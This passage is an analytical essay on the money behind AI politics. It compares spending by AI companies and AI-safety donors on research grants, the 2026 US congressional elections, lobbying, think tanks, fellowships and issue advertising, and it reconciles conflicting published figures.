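Where outside pressures do influence academics, they more often encourage silence. Professors who consult for technology companies, own shares in them, or need their chips and data have something to lose by attacking the industry. Official government language is also upbeat, and NSF presents its AI spending as "cementing the Nation's leadership". That goal fits well with proposals to make AI more reliable, but probably not with proposals to make the case for building AI more slowly in the US.

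But company money doesn't always discourage warnings. In 2023 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so a professor who hopes to work with either company probably loses nothing by saying that advanced AI is dangerous. A professor is more likely to lose out by criticizing a particular partner or supporting rules that would hurt it.

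The critics' best argument is that safety funding can influence which projects professors choose. NSF rejects more than four-fifths of research proposals, so a new funder can be attractive even if it supplies only a few percent of the field's money. Someone who studies how image classifiers fail could describe the same work as AI safety and apply to Schmidt Sciences. This probably explains part of the growth in safety papers. It is much weaker evidence that researchers' alarm about AI was bought, because technical safety grants pay for experiments and proofs, and a researcher can do good work on interpretability while thinking that talk of catastrophe is silly.

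### The subfield that depends on safety donors

People who work full time on preventing advanced AI from escaping human control have different incentives. Many work at independent organizations such as Redwood Research and Resolution, which depend heavily on Coefficient or have no other funder. If they concluded that the danger was small, their donors would have less reason to keep paying them.

Some topics within this subfield depend on very small amounts of donor money. One is corrigibility, the study of how to build an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Manifund reports that a fund for this work received more than 100 applications in its first round and awarded $132,000 to eight of them. Someone who wants to work only on corrigibility has few other places to apply.

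The funders are also closely connected. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt's safety program. That program's former head moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has asked nine outside organizations, including a Berkeley research center on AI safety and the research group FAR.AI, for advice on some of its grants, though these organizations have no vote. A researcher who offends one funder may reasonably worry about the others, although overlapping roles are inevitable among experts in a small field.

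Donors don't necessarily reward whoever sounds most frightened. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process has said it doesn't want to recommend work likely to inflame public debate about AI. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommended grant because it found the recipient's public statements objectionable. Researchers who depend on the fund have a reason to watch what they say, which includes avoiding rhetoric the donors consider reckless.

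Many people in this subfield could also earn more at a frontier company, which would give them shares as well as a salary. Someone who gives that up to work at a nonprofit probably isn't claiming to be worried about AI just to make money. A critic can answer that donors choose people who are already worried, then fund the reports and careers that make them prominent. This kind of selection explains the subfield's outlook better than bribery does, and it doesn't require anyone to be insincere. But it can't explain the opinions of the many professors who have never applied for a safety grant.

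## Which side spent more in the 2026 US elections?

The two sides each spent roughly $40 million on the 2026 congressional elections, and the groups that favor AI regulation probably spent slightly more. Spending is much less even in research, where five frontier companies outspend safety donors by at least 30 to 1. People hadn't expected such an even split in the elections, because the accelerationists had raised far more money for them than they ended up spending.

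### A $100 million threat

When the Leading the Future network launched in August 2025, it announced more than $100 million in funding, mostly from the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026) recall in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the network looked as if it would "bulldoze through the midterms". It took its plan from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had used a huge reserve of money in 2024 to punish hostile candidates and help friendly ones in both parties.

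The accelerationists led at first. In April 2026 Transformer, a publication that tracks AI groups' election filings, had counted $8.15 million from them and $3.56 million from their opponents. By late June the opponents were ahead, with nearly $28 million against $22 million, Rogelberg reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Transformer's totals for November 6, three days after the election, were $44.4 million for the opponents and $27.9 million for the accelerationists, according to Gage. The accelerationist figure is almost certainly too low, but the opponents did gain ground.

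Meanwhile, Leading the Future's donors had lost enthusiasm. The super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Curi reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) that Brockman had planned to give a second $25 million but pulled out, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Pho and Waldron found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (2026) that OpenAI employees' political donations had already lined up with Anthropic's side. A spokesman for another donor, the investor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted giving at all. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

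### How much did Leading the Future raise and spend?

Published figures for the network range from $28 million to more than $140 million, because they measure different things.

| What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Announced at launch, August 2025 | over $100 million |
| Received by the main super PAC in 2025 | $50.3 million |
| Raised by the whole network, by its own account, April 2026 | over $140 million |
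| Received by all its super PACs, early December 2026 | $80.8 million |
| Spent for or against candidates, mid-October 2026 | $28.4 million |
| Spent for or against candidates, early December 2026 | $37.6 million |

The launch figure was probably a total of pledges. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, shows that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have paid $25 million each, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. Brockman and his wife, Anna, paid $25 million in September 2025. Those gifts total $75 million, and the gift Brockman withdrew would have brought the total to exactly $100 million.

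The group's $140 million claim, made in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), is harder to check. According to NOTUS, the main super PAC reported $50.3 million for 2025 and took in another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. That leaves about $65 million that federal filings don't show. Some of it may have been promises, including Brockman's, and some may have gone to Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4).

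The $80.8 million seems to include $5 million twice. The donations that Citation Needed lists add up to just under $76 million, and its own total in July was also about $76 million. In 2025 Leading the Future transferred $5 million to Think Big, its arm that supports Democratic candidates. The tracker apparently counts that money once when donors gave it to Leading the Future and again when Think Big received it.

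The disagreement over spending affects the comparison between the sides. Hashim and Irwin put the network's spending at $28.4 million on October 16, more than Transformer's tracker showed for the entire accelerationist side three weeks later. For one candidate, Darline Graham in South Carolina, the tracker showed $3.2 million and Citation Needed shows $5.2 million. The tracker follows a hand-picked list of committees, as Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains, so it could easily miss a new one. The network's newest super PAC, Building the Future, began advertising only in mid-October and spent $2.5 million. Missing that committee would explain about a quarter of the gap, and late filings may explain some of the rest.

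The higher total of $37.6 million also fits the other evidence. Citation Needed put the network's spending at $24.7 million as of July, and *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the network's general election spending at about $10 million. Together these come to nearly $35 million, not counting the late summer primaries.

The super PACs spent about half of the roughly $76 million they received on supporting or opposing candidates. Another $5 million went to Build American AI in 2025, and the network had just over $20 million left at the end. The remaining $13 million or so presumably paid for staff, consultants and other costs, or went to the nonprofit later. Outsiders can't easily see who got it. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the group sent more than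 $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

Super PACs' post-election reports were due by December 3 and cover October 15 to November 23. They are more useful for identifying late donors than for revising spending totals, since groups must report late spending on candidates within a day. A group that waits until mid-October to become active can hide its donors until after the election, and many did, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026). Donors who gave through a 501(c)(4) are still hidden.

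### The fight over Alex Bores

About a third of all the AI money went into the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Leading the Future made him its main target and spent about $8 million against him. Groups that favor AI regulation spent about $19 million to help him. On June 23 he lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote.

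Here too the published totals differ. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $21.3 million, which covers only the two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Public First supplied about $13.2 million of that, by Citation Needed's count. Rogelberg's $27 million adds smaller groups on Bores's side. One was You Can Push Back, a super PAC started by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, which spent nearly $2 million (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the newly formed Guardrails Alliance put in $285,000. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, gives more than $29 million for the looser category of "AI and tech groups".

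Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than 2 to 1, but Bores lost. The loss doesn't show that the money had no effect, because Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million to support Lasher. With that added to the money spent against Bores, the two sides were nearly even, at about $19 million to $18 million. Lasher was also the favorite before most of the AI money arrived, so nobody knows whether Bores would have done better or worse without it.

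Lasher campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores, so the result wasn't a rejection of AI regulation either. On election night he told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them, and he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of the industry. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both sides had failed, because Leading the Future had spent $8 million and got a congressman who wants to regulate AI, while Public First couldn't claim to have elected a champion.

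Kovacevich also thought that much of the spending was meant to influence other politicians. On this view, Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who writes an AI law without the industry's approval will face millions of dollars in attack ads, and Public First wanted to show that such a person will have help. If so, the Bores race supported both messages. He was attacked and lost, but he also got more outside help than most House candidates could hope for. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

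### Anthropic's $40 million and its conditions

Public First has three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one that supports both. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), is their parent organization. Citation Needed's *Public First* has an older count, in which the super PACs had spent $23.3 million on candidates but raised only $12.9 million. Most of the difference probably came from the parent. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the Democratic super PAC in the second quarter alone.

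Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026 and another $20 million after June. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections, and The Next Web (2026) describes the gift as restricted to policy education. Some accounts add Anthropic's $40 million to the election totals, which is wrong given these restrictions.

But the condition probably didn't limit Public First's election spending much. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group said it had raised more than $80 million. Only $20 million of that had come from Anthropic, so about $60 million had come from other donors, well over twice what the group's super PACs had spent on candidates by then. The group could obey Anthropic's condition and still spend as much on elections as it wanted. It could also use Anthropic's money for policy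 work and salaries, leaving more of the other donors' money for campaigns. Outsiders can't check how the group divides its money, because it doesn't publish its donors.

Anthropic's staff faced no such condition. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs, and Peter Lofgren, an Anthropic engineer, gave just under $1 million. Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI's superalignment team, gave $400,000. Gifts from Anthropic employees in Citation Needed's list total about $3.2 million, about an eighth of what the Andreessen Horowitz founders put into Leading the Future in February 2026 alone.

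Donors also gave outside these networks. Curi reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on candidates who favor regulation, including gifts by researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research. That total is higher than the tracker's $44.4 million, which was published three weeks later, probably because the tracker's figure covers only super PACs. One donor was Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community. He told Curi that he got involved after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he didn't want AI money to silence candidates as he thinks crypto money did in 2024. If many donors reasoned this way, Leading the Future's fundraising increased donations to the candidates and groups that oppose it.

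Little of this spending is AI safety philanthropy in the ordinary sense. US law bars charities, including private foundations, from supporting or opposing candidates, so a foundation like Good Ventures can't pay for campaign ads. Most of the named donors work in AI or got rich in technology, and are spending their own money.

The $44.4 million also includes the populist groups, whose main concern isn't catastrophe. Guardrails Alliance raised $11.7 million, and Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. If they spent all of that on candidates, the other groups account for about $29 million. But Guardrails gets some of its money from AI workers, some of whom surely do fear a catastrophe, so this division by motive is only rough.

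### Money outside the federal totals

The biggest omission is the $65 million that Meta put into committees for state elections, which don't report to the Federal Election Commission. That is more than Leading the Future spent on all its federal candidates. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* says the aim is to push back against state lawmakers who support AI regulation. But by June, Meta had spent very little of the money. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, listed two of its committees as dormant, one with $45 million and one for California with $20 million. Two other Meta committees, in Texas and Illinois, had spent $1.9 million.

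Fundraising totals also make the industry look more active than it was, because most of the money was still unspent. In June, Tech Oversight's *Election 2026* (2026) showed that 17 committees had raised more than $237 million and spent $54 million. CNBC (2026) reported that the two largest networks had spent $44 million by the end of June, out of the more than $200 million they claimed to have raised.

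People in the industry also give to ordinary party groups. The Brockmans gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., President Trump's main super PAC, on top of their $25 million for Leading the Future. Tom Brown, an Anthropic cofounder, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, according to Shultz's *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (2026). Such gifts may win a company goodwill from the government, but the recipients spend the money on elections in general, so counting it as AI money would distort the comparison. For example, Elon Musk, who owns a frontier company, gave $486 million to political groups and candidates, mostly to help Republicans, according to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). His giving alone would far exceed every other figure here.

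Groups also disagree about which side Anthropic is on. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts to political groups from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer counts the groups that Anthropic funds as "pro-safety". Campaign Legal Center is asking whether a few rich companies and people have too much say over the rules for their own industry, so it makes sense to count Anthropic's money with the rest. But the total is misleading as a measure of accelerationist money because it includes spending on both sides of the Bores race.

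The next table, in millions of dollars, shows how much the answer depends on these choices. It combines Leading the Future's $37.6 million with about $2 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that backed Republicans for the Senate.

| Method | Accelerationist | Pro-regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's tracker, November 6 | 28 | 44 |
| Fuller total for the accelerationists | 40 | 44 |
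| Fuller total, without New York's 12th district | 31 | 25 |
| Fuller total, without the populist groups | 40 | 29 |
| Fuller total, plus all of Meta's $65 million | 105 | 44 |

The second row is the best estimate for federal races. White's tracker gives it some support, showing a total of $79 million for all AI super PACs just after the election. Subtracting $40 million for the accelerationists leaves about $39 million for the other groups, which would make the two sides nearly equal. Transformer may also have undercounted the pro-regulation groups, in which case they were further ahead.

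The safety side's lead should not be overstated, because the accelerationists probably spent more outside Manhattan (third row). The last row is an upper limit, and Meta may have spent far less.

### Why the results prove little

Leading the Future lost all three of the general election races that Gage identifies as competitive, including the South Carolina Senate race, its most expensive of the autumn. Annie Andrews, who ran against Graham there, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". The network's candidates won only in safe seats, except for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat in Florida.

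The populist groups had the best record. Politico counted 11 targets of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, and all of them lost. Both groups targeted Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so the count covers ten candidates. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. A group that picked vulnerable Republicans for reasons unrelated to AI might have done about as well.

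Public First's results are more informative because it backed candidates from both parties on the same issue. Its Democrats won, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania. Of the five general election Republicans that Gage names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In Florida's 25th district, Public First's Republican, Scott Singer, lost to Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future supported. Party explains these results much better than either network's money does. If voters had been choosing between views on AI, Public First's Republicans should have done better and Moskowitz should have done worse.

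The general election was also a poor test because the networks spent so little on contested races. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to those races. The two big networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, where a few million dollars can have more effect because voters can't choose by party. But the winner of the most expensive of these races still promised to regulate AI.

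Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* found that the candidate with more money behind them won 90 percent of the House and Senate races it could compare. It notes that this doesn't show money decided those races, because incumbents and favorites raise more to begin with. A better test would compare similar districts where a network did and didn't spend, but this is hard because the networks chose their races carefully.

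The ads probably didn't teach voters much about AI either. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) looked at more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", and another called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". A super PAC runs ads like these to earn the gratitude of a member of Congress, using whatever message will work in the district. Such spending could change how a politician votes on an AI bill without changing what anyone believes about AI, so it would be an odd way to manufacture a consensus about AI's dangers.

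### Small sums, and Fairshake's example

AI groups spent little by the standards of American elections. Semblen counts $3.69 billion in outside spending on House and Senate races, of which the AI super PACs' $79 million was about 2 percent. The Senate Leadership Fund alone spent $352 million. *$1.4 billion in dark money* (Legum, 2026) reports that groups with secret donors had supplied $1.4 billion by mid-October, about 18 times what the AI super PACs spent. AI money could still dominate a single primary, as it did in Manhattan, but it can't have had much effect on which party won Congress.

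Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, spent $154.5 million in 2026, about four times as much as Leading the Future, which copied Fairshake's structure of separate arms for each party and shares a strategist with it. A Fairshake spokesman pointed out that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. But White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won every race in which its candidate was already a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half its money backed losers. Crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, from returning to the Senate, and he won.

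These failures matter because much of Fairshake's power came from a reputation it earned in 2024, when it took credit for Brown's defeat. A politician who fears a $10 million attack may drop a bill before a super PAC spends anything, which is the best argument that the accelerationists were stronger than their spending totals suggest. Leading the Future had $31.5 million in its main account at the end of June, and candidates knew it. Election results can't show how many of them kept quiet about AI for that reason.

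By autumn, though, the threat didn't seem to be working very well. Candidates were publicly calling for regulation, and Leading the Future had begun to help some of them. In the weeks before October 16, it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

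## Who spends more on lobbying, think tanks and public persuasion?

AI companies spent about 14 times as much in total on federal lobbying in 2025 as AI safety groups did, or 2 to 5 times as much after a rough allowance for lobbying unrelated to AI. Safety donors probably spend more than the companies on placing AI specialists in government and on journalism about AI. Nobody can tell which side spends more on issue advertising or gives more to think tanks, because donors can keep most of that money secret.

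### Lobbying totals

Organizations that lobby the US government must report every three months how much they spent and which subjects they raised. The table gives totals in millions of dollars.

| Organization | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 2.2 |
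| Andreessen Horowitz | 1.4 (first half only) | no figure |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 0.3–0.4 | no figure |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | no figure | 0.1–0.2 (second quarter only) |

Most of the 2025 company figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI's comes from Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, Anthropic's from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and Andreessen Horowitz's from Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). The 2026 company figures are the sums of two quarterly counts by Issue One, which campaigns against big money in politics. Tech Oversight's *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions* reproduces the first count, and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) contains the second.

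The *Financial Times*, as summarized in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, gave lower figures than Issue One for two of the companies, about $6.5 million for Google and about $5 million for Microsoft in the first half of 2026. Issue One's figures may be higher because they include subsidiaries that file their own reports, such as Alphabet's self-driving car company, Waymo.

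Adding up filings can also count money twice, as regranting does. A company with its own lobbyists is supposed to include its payments to outside firms in its total, and those firms report the same money as income. POGO, a watchdog group, reported in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23 percent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own reports add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added in the outside firms' reports.

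It found that the three companies spent 61 percent more than a year earlier, and its growth rates should still be roughly right. Meta's spending hardly changed over the same period, going from $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) to $5.9 million a year later (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

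### The safety groups' lobbyists

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the nonprofit that organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* puts the fund's 2025 lobbying spending at about $420,000, with $310,000 for its own lobbying and $110,000 for an outside firm. If the first sum includes the second, the total is $310,000. The wiki's automatic check couldn't confirm either number.

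Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a separate organization that can lobby, filed two reports for the second quarter of 2026, according to Legis1, a site that summarizes lobbying filings. Each lists $110,000 paid to the same firm and the same four lobbyists, so they may describe a single payment. AI Policy Network Inc, a smaller group, has spent $130,000 across four filings to lobby Congress about dangers including uncontrolled superintelligence, according to its Congress.wiki page.

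Three better-known groups also try to influence governments. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies Congress on AI rules, and a U.S. Senate filing lists it as the client of an outside lobbyist. Encode AI began as a youth movement and works mostly on state laws. ControlAI campaigns against building superintelligence. In January 2026 it joined the German parliament's lobby register, where the Bundestag (2026) lists its lobbying expenses for 2025 as zero euros.

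If each of these three spent twice as much on federal lobbying as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Open Philanthropy Action Fund spent $220,000 every quarter, then all the safety groups together spent about $4 million in a year. The six companies with full 2025 figures spent about $60 million. Without Anthropic, the companies' total was $57 million, 14 times the safety groups' total. The safety groups' total is a guess, but the true figure would have to be several times higher for them to have outspent the companies.

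The gap is smaller when measured by the number of lobbyists. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted every pairing of a lobbyist with a client that reported lobbying on AI in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the 6,110 pairings. The other 18 percent includes unions and universities as well as advocacy groups, so the safety groups' share must be small. But the corporate share includes hospitals, retailers and film companies, many of which buy AI or worry about it rather than build it. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, 91, and Andreessen Horowitz had 42.

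Anthropic's lobbying is hard to assign to one side. It lobbies on AI safety standards and export controls, and the $3.5 million it spent in the first half of 2026 is probably more than all the safety groups spent together. It also lobbies on military procurement and AI in health care, where it has products to sell. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that forced its models offline, so some of its lobbying that quarter was to defend itself. Still, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

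### How much of the lobbying is about AI?

A lobbying report gives the total spent in a quarter and lists the subjects covered, but not how much was spent on each. Meta's lobbyists worked on AI transparency in the second quarter of 2026, but also on child safety, privacy and energy. Child safety alone could justify a large budget, since Meta faces thousands of lawsuits over harm to young users. Issue One reports that the company tried to have a Senate bill grant it legal immunity from such claims. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in cryptocurrency, lobbies on digital assets and money laundering rules.

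No filing shows what share of Meta's, Alphabet's or Microsoft's lobbying spending concerned AI. If it was 20 percent, which is a guess, the three companies together spent just under $10 million on AI lobbying in 2025. Adding all of OpenAI's and Nvidia's lobbying spending brings the total to about $18 million, or between 4 and 5 times the safety groups' $4 million. If Anthropic's whole lobbying budget is counted on the safety side, the ratio falls to about 2.5 to 1.

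The total for all industries is much larger. Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. If the same guess is right, safety groups account for about 3 percent of that. The rest isn't all accelerationist money. For example, a hospital association that asks Congress for clear rules on medical AI isn't trying to speed up the development of superintelligence.

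Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two critics of corporate lobbying, estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spends €151 million a year lobbying EU institutions. The figure is of limited use for this comparison because it covers all digital policy, from app stores to data protection, and the EU register doesn't separate out AI.

### What the filings leave out

Federal lobbying reports cover contact with officials and preparation for it, but not advertising, most public relations work or gifts to think tanks. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a client doesn't have to register.

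State lobbying is missing as well, and both sides do a lot of it. Encode AI and another safety group, the Secure AI Project, hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. The Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its donors. Companies also try to influence regulators in ways the reports miss. Tanglis and O'Grady describe former members of the federal energy commission who now work for firms that represent or promote data centers.

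Personal access is probably the biggest omission from this comparison. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen all sit on a White House advisory council on AI. No safety donor has comparable access to the Trump administration. *Money in Politics Roundup* (Massoglia, 2025) also lists donations to President Trump's 2025 inauguration of $1 million each from Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and $750,000 from Microsoft.

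A company's lobbying spending can be a poor measure of its influence. Nvidia spent less than a fifth as much as Meta on lobbying in 2025, but the White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, a decision worth far more to Nvidia than it spent on lobbying. Nvidia did increase its lobbying spending about sevenfold that year, but it would have had influence without the increase, because its chief executive has access to the president and its chips matter to US foreign policy.

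### Think tanks and fellowships

Private foundations in the US can't earmark grants for lobbying, so safety donors that want to influence policy have a strong reason to fund research and people instead. In 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. That averages $11 million a year, about 26 times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025.

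In December 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a large research organization that works mainly for the US government. It also reported that RAND had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND has close ties to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose founder, Jason Matheny, took over RAND in 2022.

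Neither grant is purely for AI safety. CSET spends much of its time on China, computer chips and military technology, and RAND's money also covered biosecurity. CSET does produce some evidence that suits a funder who thinks AI safety is neglected. Its Emerging Technology Observatory found that only 2 percent of AI research was about safety. Outsiders should check that count, but the funding doesn't make it wrong.

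The Horizon fellowships drew more criticism. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, started with Open Philanthropy's money, pays for people with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It replaced a similar program that Open Philanthropy had run itself. In October 2023, Politico described the fellows as part of a billionaire-backed network that was steering Washington's attention toward far-off catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. Critics quoted in the article also thought the rules this network favored would benefit the leading AI companies.

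Horizon replied that it doesn't promote effective altruism or any other ideology, and that its funders don't choose the fellows or direct their work. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a donor doesn't need to give orders if the program attracts people who already share the donor's concerns. The critics also had a point about disclosure, since someone who asks a senator's office for help with an AI bill should be able to find out who pays the adviser they meet.

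In another article that December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The safety side probably had more people in these jobs. Horizon was still recruiting in 2025 for fellowships starting in 2026.

Judged by federal legislation, the fellows have achieved little. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, and Tanglis and O'Grady wrote in early 2026 that Congress had still failed to regulate AI meaningfully. The fellows may have made congressional staff take AI more seriously, but ChatGPT did too, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

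Company gifts to think tanks are the least visible money on the other side. Many think tanks list corporate donors only in broad bands and don't say what the money was for, so outsiders can't tell how much of it concerns AI. The best-known dispute over such gifts came in 2017, when the think tank New America parted ways with a team of researchers who had praised a European fine against Google. The *New York Times* reported that Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999. New America denied that Google played any part in the split. Either way, researchers elsewhere could see the risk of criticizing a big donor, and safety donors' grantees face the same risk.

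### Advertising and the press

Safety donors have put more disclosed money into journalism. The grants already described total about $11 million, not counting the Future of Life Institute's payments to online creators. AI companies have less need to fund reporters, since their product launches get covered anyway and their ordinary advertising makes AI look useful. That advertising isn't counted as political spending, though it may improve AI's reputation more than policy ads would.

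Paid issue campaigns are much bigger than the journalism grants. In November 2025 the Leading the Future network announced a $10 million campaign for a single federal AI law, run by its nonprofit, Build American AI. According to Citation Needed, the nonprofit runs issue campaigns and "grassroots" organizing and presents them as broad public support for the industry's agenda. Most of its donors are secret, and ads that don't mention candidates are mostly exempt from federal election reporting, so the real total could be well above $10 million.

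Innovation Council Action appeared in March 2026 with a pledge to spend more than $100 million on the midterms, according to *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (Moore, 2026). Taylor Budowich, a former Trump campaign official, runs the group, and the White House adviser David Sacks backs it. Axios reported that the group planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose.

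It is unclear how much of the pledged $100 million the group spent. As a 501(c)(4), it has to report spending that openly supports or opposes candidates, but not spending on a scorecard, a website or a general ad about beating China. The pledge may also have been partly for show, since a group that mainly wants to frighten lawmakers can get some of the benefit by announcing a large sum. The fund that Leading the Future advertised was about twice what it spent on candidates.

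Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action's policy education work is the largest disclosed sum for public persuasion, and it went to the pro-regulation side. It is four times the size of Build American AI's announced campaign. But the money came from a frontier AI company, so it isn't evidence that philanthropists paid to sway public opinion. If Innovation Council Action spent even half of its pledge, the accelerationists spent more.

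### The fight over state AI laws

The repeated attempts to stop states from regulating AI are the best test of how much this spending influences policy. In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. The biggest AI companies wanted one national standard, or at least relief from dozens of different ones. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

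The companies spent far more on lobbying. Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft spent a combined average of about $12 million a quarter in 2025, though no one can say how much of that went to lobbying over the ban. OpenAI spent about $770,000 in the second quarter, and Andreessen Horowitz $790,000. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent roughly $100,000 a quarter. The industry wasn't united, since Anthropic also lobbied on the bill's AI provisions and its chief executive publicly opposed the ban. Neither Leading the Future nor Public First existed yet.

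Campaign donations didn't secure the key votes either. Massoglia found that in October 2024 Altman gave the legal maximum of $3,300 each to Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn. Cruz led the push for the ban. Blackburn negotiated a compromise with him, then abandoned it and sponsored the amendment that removed the ban. Her state, Tennessee, had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she didn't want Congress to override it. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the ban, had also received the maximum from Altman, but he had announced two days before the vote that he wouldn't run again, so he had little need for campaign donations.

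State politicians had their own reasons to object. A group of 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, signed a letter against the ban, according to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*. Americans for Responsible Innovation helped organize the letter, so safety advocates deserve some credit, but state lawmakers need little persuasion to oppose a federal law that cancels their own. The ban also contained nothing to replace the state laws, which covered deepfakes and children's safety as well as catastrophic risks. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who works on AI policy, told CNBC there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing."

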